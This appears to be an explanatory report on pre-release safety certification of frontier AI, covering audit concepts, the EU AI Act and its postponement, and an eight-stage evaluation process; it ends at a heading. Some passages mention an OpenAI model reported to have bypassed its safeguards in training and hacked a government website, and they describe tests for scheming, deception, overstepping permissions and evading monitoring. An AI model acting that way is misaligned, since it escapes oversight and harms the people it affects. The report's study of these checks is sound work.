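# Certifying the Safety of AI Systems Before Release When No Regulator Can Yet Enforce It

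## What certification is, and what is missing without a regulator

Safety certification is a formal statement by an outside party that a product, or the organisation behind it, meets a specified standard. People rely on it for things they cannot inspect themselves, such as the wiring inside an appliance. In 2026 lawmakers and AI companies began to ask for something similar for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement supporting independent evaluations, and that the heads of leading AI companies had promised to let outside auditors evaluate their models.

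Some of this testing already happens, but most of what would make a certificate dependable does not exist yet. Comparing AI systems with a product that has all of it is the easiest way to see what is missing.

### Five activities and one kettle

Suppose an American employer buys an electric kettle for the staff kitchen. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, requires outside approval for many kinds of electrical equipment in workplaces, and this example assumes the kettle is one of them.

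A technician who boils a kettle dry and records how hot the casing gets is testing the kettle. In AI, a test is usually called an evaluation, and it measures what a system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It produces a finding, such as that the casing reached 80 degrees or that the model completed a hacking task in three runs out of ten. Whether 80 degrees is too hot is a separate question that the measurement can't answer.

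In an audit, the auditor goes to the factory, reads the production records and checks the maker's claim that every kettle leaves with the same cut-off switch as the sample in the laboratory. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, somebody must define the requirements before an audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an auditor interviews staff and reads governance records as well as probing the model.

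Certification is a statement that a product meets its requirements, signed by someone who has reviewed the evaluation results. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, only a third party can certify, meaning someone who is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product. A maker who signs for its own product has issued a declaration, and a consultant who works under the maker's control counts as the maker. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the CE mark on European goods indicates that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU rules, and it does not satisfy the American requirement for an outside laboratory's mark. By the same reasoning, when a frontier AI developer announces that its model has stayed within the company's own safety limits, it is making a declaration.

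Accreditation is a finding that a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It does not assess the products the laboratory certifies. OSHA calls this recognition, and states that recognising a laboratory does not endorse the equipment that the laboratory certifies.

Enforcement is the legal power to demand information, block or withdraw a product, or impose penalties. OSHA's inspectors, for example, check workplace equipment for a recognised laboratory's mark, and statute gives them the power to cite and fine an employer whose equipment lacks it. According to the ISO/IEC text, a certificate alone is not a contractual or legal guarantee.

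Writers on AI use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify. The broad term is useful for surveying legislation, but it can mislead customers. If a company says that outside experts tested its model, it is reporting an evaluation, but a hurried reader may think someone certified the model.

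### The chain behind a certificate

The kettle's certificate has value because it is backed by a standard, a test, a certifier, an accreditor, and a consequence for failure.

A standard defines what it means to pass. For electrical goods, organisations such as the American National Standards Institute publish the test standards, and OSHA decides which ones are appropriate. Without a standard, a reader of the certificate learns only that someone examined the product and was satisfied. Frontier AI is close to that position. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry showing that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. A standard that outsiders cannot read is little better than none. CBS News' *White House framework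 for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Testing supplies facts about the particular object, without which a certificate is only an opinion about a design. Those facts have to stay true, so OSHA expects its recognised laboratories to carry out follow-up inspections of production, in case the kettles on sale no longer match the one tested. Test results for an AI model go out of date faster, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A reader of an AI certificate therefore needs to know which version the evaluators tested, and when, far more than a buyer of kettles does.

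A certifier provides a safety judgement from someone with nothing to gain from the result. OSHA requires certifiers to be completely independent of the manufacturers and vendors who want a pass, and of the employers who have to buy approved equipment. Without such a certifier, people have to rely on the maker's word. AI evaluators today mostly work under contract to the companies whose models they examine, so their independence is open to question.

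Certifiers also need to be assessed, which is the job of an accreditor. Before OSHA recognises a laboratory, it reviews the application, generally inspects the premises, and publishes its preliminary finding for 30 days of comment. Afterwards it audits the laboratory regularly, restricts it to the test standards within its approved scope, and makes it apply for renewal every five years. Without an accreditor, any firm could certify kettles, and buyers would have to assess the laboratory themselves, which is no easier than assessing the kettle. For frontier AI, accreditation is still at the stage of proposals and early legislation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Accreditation need not wait for a regulator, because under the ISO/IEC scheme an accreditor's authority can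 come from contracts or market acceptance as well as from government.

The consequence for failure gives a maker a reason to take the other four seriously. OSHA has authority only over employers, so its rules don't require a kettle manufacturer to certify anything. Manufacturers pay for certification because their customers would otherwise face the penalty. A certification regime can therefore put pressure on buyers instead of makers, and a regime for AI could in principle start the same way. Without pressure on either, a certificate may still be accurate, but a maker that expects to fail can skip certification and sell the product anyway. Readers of the certificates then learn only about the makers that volunteered.

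People who work on AI audits disagree about how much legal consequences improve the audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test only to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied, in effect, that organisations under a legal duty tend to do the least that satisfies it. Both are probably right, and which effect matters more depends on the standard. A kettle maker that does the bare minimum under a mature standard still produces a safe kettle. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about which AI risks matter most or how they might arise, so nobody can be as confident that an AI system meeting the bare minimum would be safe.

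### Three kinds of institutional gap

The complaint that "nobody can enforce this" covers three different situations.

- The body does not exist: Britain has no statutory regulator for frontier AI, and a House of Commons committee asked the government in November 2026 to appoint one.
- The body exists but lacks staff or money: CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
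- The body has staff but no legal power: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before release, yet it cannot compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out.

Fixing one gap does little for another. An understaffed testing centre needs money and more staff, but money does not give a centre legal powers it lacks. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, which will pay for more testing but does not change the institute's legal position. The institute still relies on voluntary cooperation. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report of the Commons inquiry, a company under such an arrangement may still withhold a new model until launch,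 keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when government testers disagree with its own assessment.

According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result, with powers to delay or prohibit deployment. In the kettle example, ministers would set the limits behind the standard, UK AISI's role would be close to testing, and the regulator would impose the consequences of failing.

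The reader of a test report also loses something different in each case. If a body does not exist, one step of certification is missing. If it is understaffed, its work may be late, thin or unpublished. If it is capable but has no legal power, its work may be excellent, but it covers only the models that developers chose to hand over.

### Why testing arrives before enforcement

A developer and an evaluator can arrange a test by contract. The evaluator needs access and some computing power, and the developer often has its own reasons to agree. Brundage and colleagues list several: finding a problem before it becomes a costly incident, winning over hesitant enterprise and government customers, and having evidence to show a court. Governments can start this way too. Britain set up UK AISI in November 2023, and three years later the institute still does its testing without a frontier AI statute.

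This speed has drawbacks. Developers typically grant access to non-public information under custom terms that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They can also withdraw access. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal right to it in the meantime.

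Powers to block or punish take longer because a legislature has to grant them, and then somebody has to appoint officials and pay them. In California, for example, a panel of experts proposed in November 2026 that state officials should be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. The proposal remains a recommendation until a bill passes, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

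Passing a statute does not put certification in place immediately either. The Occupational Safety and Health Act dates from 1970, but OSHA did not issue its regulations for recognising laboratories until 1988, and it recognised the first organisation in 1989. Engineers understood the products involved far better than anyone understands frontier models.

Early testing is still useful. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access and disclosure as a kind of soft law that shapes what a later regulator can realistically demand. That seems right, and it applies to bad habits too. If developers get used to choosing their evaluators and editing the reports, a regulator will have to start by taking those privileges away.

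### What "pre-deployment" covers

A pre-deployment check takes place before a model goes into use. It may evaluate a partly trained model, the finished model, or the safeguards around it, such as refusals and filters. Frontier developers use their models themselves before releasing them, so the pre-deployment period ends earlier than the day of public release, which news reports and official statements often treat as its end.

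*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. Its example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence capabilities, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Brundage and colleagues count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by internal or external parties. An evaluation in the fifth week of ordinary staff use is therefore not "pre-deployment" under their definition, even if the company calls it that.

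The case for an earlier line is that internal use may be riskier than public use. Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI models, distinguishes internal deployment by its lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application. Staff may work with a less restricted version, connect it to systems that no customer could reach, and use it for sensitive work. In its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the firm therefore asks companies to test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, before using them internally.

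Events in 2026 strengthened the case for checks during training. An OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, AFP reported. Requiring a certificate before public release, or a check before internal use, would not have prevented this, because the model was still in training. In November, California's governor published recommendations that would require independent testing and verification through training, development and deployment, according to the text carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise lists weak controls on training, containment and internal pre-release deployment among the gaps in British safeguards.

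Public release is still a practical point at which to require a certificate, because its date is public and outsiders can check whether the certificate came first. Internal use has no such date and is hard to separate from testing. Developers have to run a model to evaluate it, so a ban on all uncertified internal use would prohibit the tests needed for certification. A workable rule would have to distinguish testing a model from using it for other work, and someone would need the right to inspect the company to see which it was doing. A contract can grant that right, but only for as long as the developer agrees.

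Release also matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The parliamentary inquiry heard that some models cannot be reliably recalled once people have copied and distributed them widely. A check before release is the last chance to keep such models out of circulation.

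## Certification standards, and the European law that depends on them

"Safe" is too vague for a certifier to test, so someone has to specify what to measure, how to measure it and what level is unacceptable. The European Union has gone furthest in building such specifications into law, but in July 2026 it postponed a large part of that law, partly because the specifications were late.

### What makes a requirement certifiable

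A certifiable requirement has five parts: a defined object, a measurable property, a test method, a threshold, and a decision rule that turns the measurements into a pass or a fail. When a requirement has all five, competent certifiers who examine the same product should reach the same verdict. The decision rule is easy to overlook, but without one, a laboratory that tests five kettles and finds that one exceeds the temperature limit cannot tell whether the product fails.

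Demands on AI models are rarely this exact at first. A typical one is that "the model gives novices no serious help with weapons". The table shows this demand rewritten as a requirement, with a kettle for comparison. All figures are illustrative.

| Part | Kettle | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One kettle design, as shops sell it | One named version of the model, as customers get it, with its filters and web search on |
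| Property | Highest casing temperature after the kettle boils dry | How much more often novices complete a harmless stand-in for weapons work when they have the model |
| Test method | A sensor at a fixed spot on the casing, at mains voltage | 200 novices, split at random into two equal groups; both have the internet and one also has the model; experts grade the work without knowing who had it |
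| Threshold | 80 degrees | 10 percentage points |
| Decision rule | Test five kettles; all must stay below 80 degrees | Pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 10 points |

Suppose 20 of the 100 novices without the model complete the task, and 24 of the 100 with it. The difference is 4 points, well under the 10-point threshold. But with groups this small, the confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the results) reaches about 15 points, so the model fails. It would have passed if the rule had compared only the measured difference with the threshold.

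Developers already run experiments of this general kind, known as uplift trials. Anthropic used them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. However, every cell in the table's last column narrows part of the original demand.

A certificate can cover either the bare model or the product with its safeguards. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold may still go on sale once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The bare model may therefore be able to help a novice cause harm even though the filtered product refuses. A certificate for the filtered product does not cover the risk that someone steals the model and runs it without the filters.

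Developers also define "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science or engineering degree, and the technology company G42 means someone with only introductory biology experience. A model could help graduates a lot but barely help beginners, so a test's result can depend on which volunteers are chosen.

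A subtler problem arises if the comparison group may use every AI tool already on the market, because a new model then passes as long as it helps novices only slightly more than those tools do. Ten models in a row could add 4 points each, and with large enough trials all ten would pass, even though the novices' success rate had climbed by 40 points. OpenAI avoids this by comparing against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind by comparing against a world without generative AI. These baselines are fixed but hard to reproduce, because the organisers would have to keep the comparison group away from newer tools, including the AI summaries that now appear above ordinary search results.

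Evaluators also cannot settle the matter by asking novices to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. The certificate then depends on an expert's opinion that the two tasks are similar enough.

The hardest word to replace is "serious". The trial does not show that 10 points is the right limit. A defensible number would depend on how many people might attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how many deaths society will tolerate as a risk of having the technology. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to this reasoning because it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but somebody still has to supply the figures. Supplying them is a political decision that a testing laboratory has no special authority to make.

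A certifier could therefore honestly sign a statement that a named version of a model raised novices' success on a named task by less than 10 points. The same evidence would not justify signing the original sentence, so a buyer would be wrong to read that claim into the certificate.

### What a pass proves

Current standards and schemes deal with these difficulties in different ways, mostly by focusing on something easier to assess than a model's dangerous capabilities.

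ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. It is practical to certify against because auditors can check fairly reliably whether a company assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews its systems on schedule. Certification shows that the company has these arrangements and follows them, but not how any particular model behaves.

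There is little evidence for the usual defence of management-system certification, which is the plausible idea that well-run companies build better systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both how a system is built and its results, and tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They call the link between good process and good outcomes a widely accepted premise, and acknowledge that proving it would take long-term studies across many fields. They also class ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. Until someone does those studies, a buyer should treat a management-system certificate as a sign of diligence and look for separate evidence about the product.

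On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI), which already certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, announced three schemes for assessing products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what a customer gets from each.

- The performance assessment for large language models tests a finished application, such as a customer-service chatbot, for correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of its summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation with strengths and areas for improvement.
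- The risk management assessment examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product. It draws on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and on the standard ISO/IEC 23894. Successful companies get a certificate, a technical report and the right to show BSI's Mark of Trust.
- The biometric assessment follows the procedure in European law for systems such as remote face recognition.

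The performance assessment produces the most direct evidence about behaviour, but it ends in an evaluation report, and the customer must judge whether the scores are good enough. The risk management assessment ends in a certificate, but the certificate covers only how a company handles the product's risks. A product could have a well-documented list of dangers, with someone responsible for each, and still carry more risk than most buyers would accept. BSI's schemes also cover little about frontier risks. They address problems such as toxicity and bad summaries, which matter for a bank's chatbot but have almost nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

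Frontier developers' own safety frameworks address weapons and hacking. METR traces the idea of such frameworks to its own work in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published them. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. Some of the thresholds would be very hard for a certifier to check. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that understanding of frontier risk is still developing and flexibility helps. xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which an outsider can check more easily, though a precise score is of little use if the benchmark is poor.

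Each company writes the standard it would be certified against, and all twelve frameworks provide for the company to revise it. A pass would show that a developer had followed its own policy at the time. A firm with strict thresholds might fail where one with lax thresholds would pass, so certification could not be used to compare developers, and it would reward companies for promising less.

Legislators have begun to attach duties to these documents. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. An outside checker can then compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, though the developer still decides where the thresholds lie.

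### How a high-risk system gets through the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets out every step from requirement to legal consequence, at least on paper. Its certification rules cover "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

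The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must then carry out a conformity assessment. The kind of system determines who does the assessing.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Date the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting software, and most other Annex III uses | The provider itself (internal control, Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
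| Remote face recognition and other high-risk biometrics | A notified body (Annex VII), unless the provider has applied suitable standards and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety component in a lift or medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity, with no outsider involved. A recruitment tool may carry the CE mark on this basis.

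Annex VII involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the work. The body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and the datasets. If satisfied, it issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate.

To be designated as a notified body, an organisation applies to a member state's notifying authority with evidence of its competence and independence, usually accreditation by the national accreditation body. If the authority agrees, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, and two months if it relies on other documents. The organisation may issue certificates with legal effect only after this process is complete. Accreditation and designation can be months apart. Biometric Update reports that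 the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, for biometric AI by March 2026, but by mid-October DEKRA had still not announced that any state had designated it.

The Act's requirements are so broad that applying them takes standards. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without specifying a method, threshold or decision rule for assessing it. The EU leaves those details to harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching legal requirement. A provider may use another method, but must then show from scratch that the method is good enough.

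The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the law means in practice, and outsiders have trouble following their work. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Late standards and the Omnibus

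In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the August one that the Commission set in June 2025. This chronology comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, when one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

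The one standard that is ready, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. So the first European standard for AI again applies to the organisation. Providers still have no harmonised standard for accuracy, robustness, data quality or human oversight, the requirements that concern the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill the gap, because the Commission has not published that standard as a harmonised one.

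Late harmonised standards push more makers of biometric systems towards notified bodies, which member states were also late in designating. Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), these companies may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute, to the requirements for the system itself. Where neither exists, they must go to a notified body. Applying EN 18286 does not meet this condition, because it covers quality management, which belongs to a different part of the Act.

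Governments were also behind schedule. The Act's provisions on notified bodies and national authorities began to apply in August 2025, but Germany's implementing law cleared the Bundesrat, its upper chamber, only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, the German testing organisations' association. The association urged the government to build up its supervisory staff quickly. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft in May.

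EU legislators responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its recitals, they write that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because of delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

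The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the text on 16 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have applied. Companies could expect the change because the Council had promised its agreement in May, but the old date remained law until late July.

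### An assessment without legal force

BSI launched its biometric scheme during this delay. The scheme follows the Annex VII procedure, but BSI is running it as a pilot because no member state has yet designated BSI as a notified body. Until one does, the service can help a company prepare for conformity assessment but cannot provide the certification that the law will require, according to Biometric Update.

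A company might still pay BSI for an assessment. BSI's assessors can find a missing test or a badly documented dataset while there is time to fix it, and an investor or customer may accept their report as evidence. If the state later designates BSI and its approval gains legal force, its assessors will already have practice examining real systems.

A failed pilot assessment does not keep a product off the market, and the company can keep the result private unless a contract requires disclosure. A pass binds nobody, so the notified body that eventually handles the case may reach a different conclusion, particularly once the missing standards are published and set thresholds that BSI had to judge for itself. Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work, and what the certificate will be recognised for. For the pilot, each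 buyer decides that last question.

Several other firms, including SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, sell similar services, from gap analysis to voluntary conformity assessments. A customer who sees a familiar testing company's logo could easily mistake any of these for the legal certificate. The firms benefit from demand for outside checks, so their market research calls for some caution, including the survey BSI cites in which 67% of business leaders said outside validation would increase their trust in AI tools.

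### Was the delay necessary?

The practical case for postponement is strong. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first draft of the Omnibus, cited delays in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies. A biometrics company that needs a notified body's certificate can't lawfully sell its product, however safe, if its country has no notified body. Companies that assess themselves would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged their guesses differently. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a lawyers' briefing written before the Omnibus passed, missing guidance and standards were making the August 2026 date unrealistic for many businesses.

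The delay, however, harmed job applicants, migrants and others whom the rules were meant to protect, as well as companies that had spent money to be ready on time. The standards organisations missed two deadlines, the Commission missed its own, and National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that member states struggled to appoint enforcers, but none of them was penalised. Anyone who watched this has learned that they can get more time by being unprepared, if enough others are unprepared too.

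The legislators tried to discourage companies from expecting another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension. The advice is sensible, but the old dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

The defence is more convincing for some systems than for others. For biometrics, it is hard to see what else the EU could have done quickly, short of waiving the outside check. The shortage of notified bodies is irrelevant to CV-sorting software and the other self-assessed uses, because the Act never required an outside check for them. Only the missing standards matter for those uses, and companies may lawfully comply without them. The Act also lets the Commission write common specifications when the standards organisations miss a deadline. Drafting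 those would have taken time and expertise too, but the work could have started in 2025.

The delay also gives companies 16 more months to use the exemption for older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, with some special treatment for systems that public authorities use. The Act had a rule of this kind from the start, but the postponement lets more products benefit from it, possibly including smart glasses. Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned in early December 2026 that some features of AI eyewear may count as remote biometric identification. The Act bans certain uses of that technology and treats others as high-risk. If a company brought out glasses in the high-risk class in November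 2027, it could sell them without any assessment under the Act and keep selling the same design after the deadline. The lack of standards explains why the EU postponed the assessment, but not why such a product should be permanently exempt.

### Frontier models: an enforcer and no certificate

The EU has a certificate for high-risk products, but nobody is ready to enforce it. General-purpose models, which include frontier models, do have an enforcer, but the EU has no certificate for them. They do not go through conformity assessment, no notified body examines them, and developers do not need the Commission's approval before release.

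The Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models direct duties instead, which began to apply in August 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

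The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign, explains how to do so. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, and a developer that follows it can expect the Commission to take this into account. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

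Parts of the Code would suit a certifier well. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the Code's eighth commitment, explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities, so an auditor could work through it much as they would an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and a pass would prove much the same kind of thing.

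The Code goes further than California's law on dangerous capabilities. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a further warning threshold. But as under California's law, developers make the central choice of where to set the tiers, so two signatories can measure the same danger against different limits and both comply.

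Outside testing was the most disputed point while experts drafted the Code. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that relying on internal testing alone lets developers write and grade their own exam. They noted that EU law already requires third-party checks for syringes and boilers, and yearly outside audits for very large online platforms. They added that a carmaker can insist that its suppliers get certified, whereas a start-up that builds on a large company's model must accept that company's terms. Industry representatives opposed a mandate, and the shortage of qualified assessors was a fair objection. To address the shortage, Soder and Oueslati proposed requiring outside assessment by default and excusing a developer only if a four-week search found no suitable assessor.

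The final Code, from July 2025, took a similar approach. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception handles a shortage of assessors more narrowly than the Omnibus did, because it excuses a developer only after it has looked for an evaluator. It also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly, so a regulator would need to check how hard they had tried.

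The Commission has been able to perform that kind of check since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers are stronger than those of the UK and US governments' testing bodies.

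As enforcement began, the Commission announced mostly preparatory steps. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a panel of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting. The Commission also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel through which companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider. McConvey (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe’s technology strategy*, cited an AP report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for this enforcement, had 38 new employees. These steps give the office ways to learn about problems and people to investigate them, but they are not findings about any particular model.

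The Commission's powers also apply mainly after a model is released. A provider must assess systemic risks before it puts a model on the market, but it does not need the Commission to agree with the assessment first. If the provider has set its tiers too high or tested too little, the model may already be in wide use by the time an official notices, or impossible to recall if its weights are open.

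## The stages of an evaluation, from first trigger to release decision

Developers in Europe, Britain and the United States do not need official approval to release a frontier model, so they and the evaluators they invite decide what to check and in what order. Companies divide the work differently, but a full evaluation has eight stages.

A hypothetical developer is about to train a model called Heron, which it expects to be the most capable on the market. It has hired an outside certifier, whose only power comes from the contract. The certifier can refuse to sign, but only the developer can halt the training or cancel the launch.

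### Eight stages for one model

| Stage | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Training plan and release date | Developer notifies the certifier | A schedule of tests | The developer expects a dangerous capability and has no safeguards for it |
| 2. Secured test environment | An early version of Heron and isolated computers | Developer builds the environment; outside testers attack it | A containment report | Any route to the live internet |
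| 3. Capability tests, safeguards off | Heron without refusals or filters | Developer and specialist evaluators | A capability level for each danger | A level that no available safeguard can handle |
| 4. Safeguard tests | Heron as customers will get it | Testers who pose as attackers | A list of successful attacks | An attack that the developer cannot fix |
| 5. Conduct tests | Heron with tools and realistic work | Developer and evaluators | Rates of deception and overstepping | Serious misconduct, or signs that Heron distorted earlier results |
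| 6. Security review | Access records and storage systems | Security auditors | A list of weaknesses | A realistic way to steal the model |
| 7. Release decision | A safety case built on the earlier results | Developer's leaders decide; certifier signs or refuses | Full release, limited release or none | A safety claim that the evidence does not support |
| 8. Monitoring and retesting | Usage data, incidents and changes to Heron | Developer monitors; certifier reviews | A renewed, narrowed or withdrawn certificate | Serious harm, or a change the certificate does not cover |

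The trigger for an evaluation can be training compute, capability or a planned release. Suppose the standard requires an evaluation for any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations. Heron's developer can calculate how much compute the run will use before training begins. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained with better methods can be more capable than a larger one.

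A capability trigger would catch the smaller model. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI wants industry-wide thresholds, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, but it does not show which dangerous skills a model has learned.

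A planned release is the easiest trigger for outsiders to see, but it comes last. A careful standard would start the evaluation at whichever of the three triggers came first.

An early start also gives the certifier time to find specialists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a developer could share before a training run: the expected dates, compute and capability level, and a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains. If the expected capability level would cross a danger threshold, the certifier can ask about safeguards before the developer pays for training.

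In stage 3, testers switch off Heron's refusals and filters and give it useful tools, so they can see what it could do for someone who stole it or for a user who got past the filters. They grade each danger separately. If Heron falls well below the threshold for weapons but exceeds the one for hacking, testers in stage 4 try to get the finished product, with its filters on, to help with hacking.

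In stage 5, testers give Heron ordinary work, without attacking it, and check whether it exceeds its permissions, misreports what it did or evades monitoring. In stage 6, auditors check whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could copy the model and run it without its filters. Eleven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared include measures against this kind of theft.

### Why the order matters

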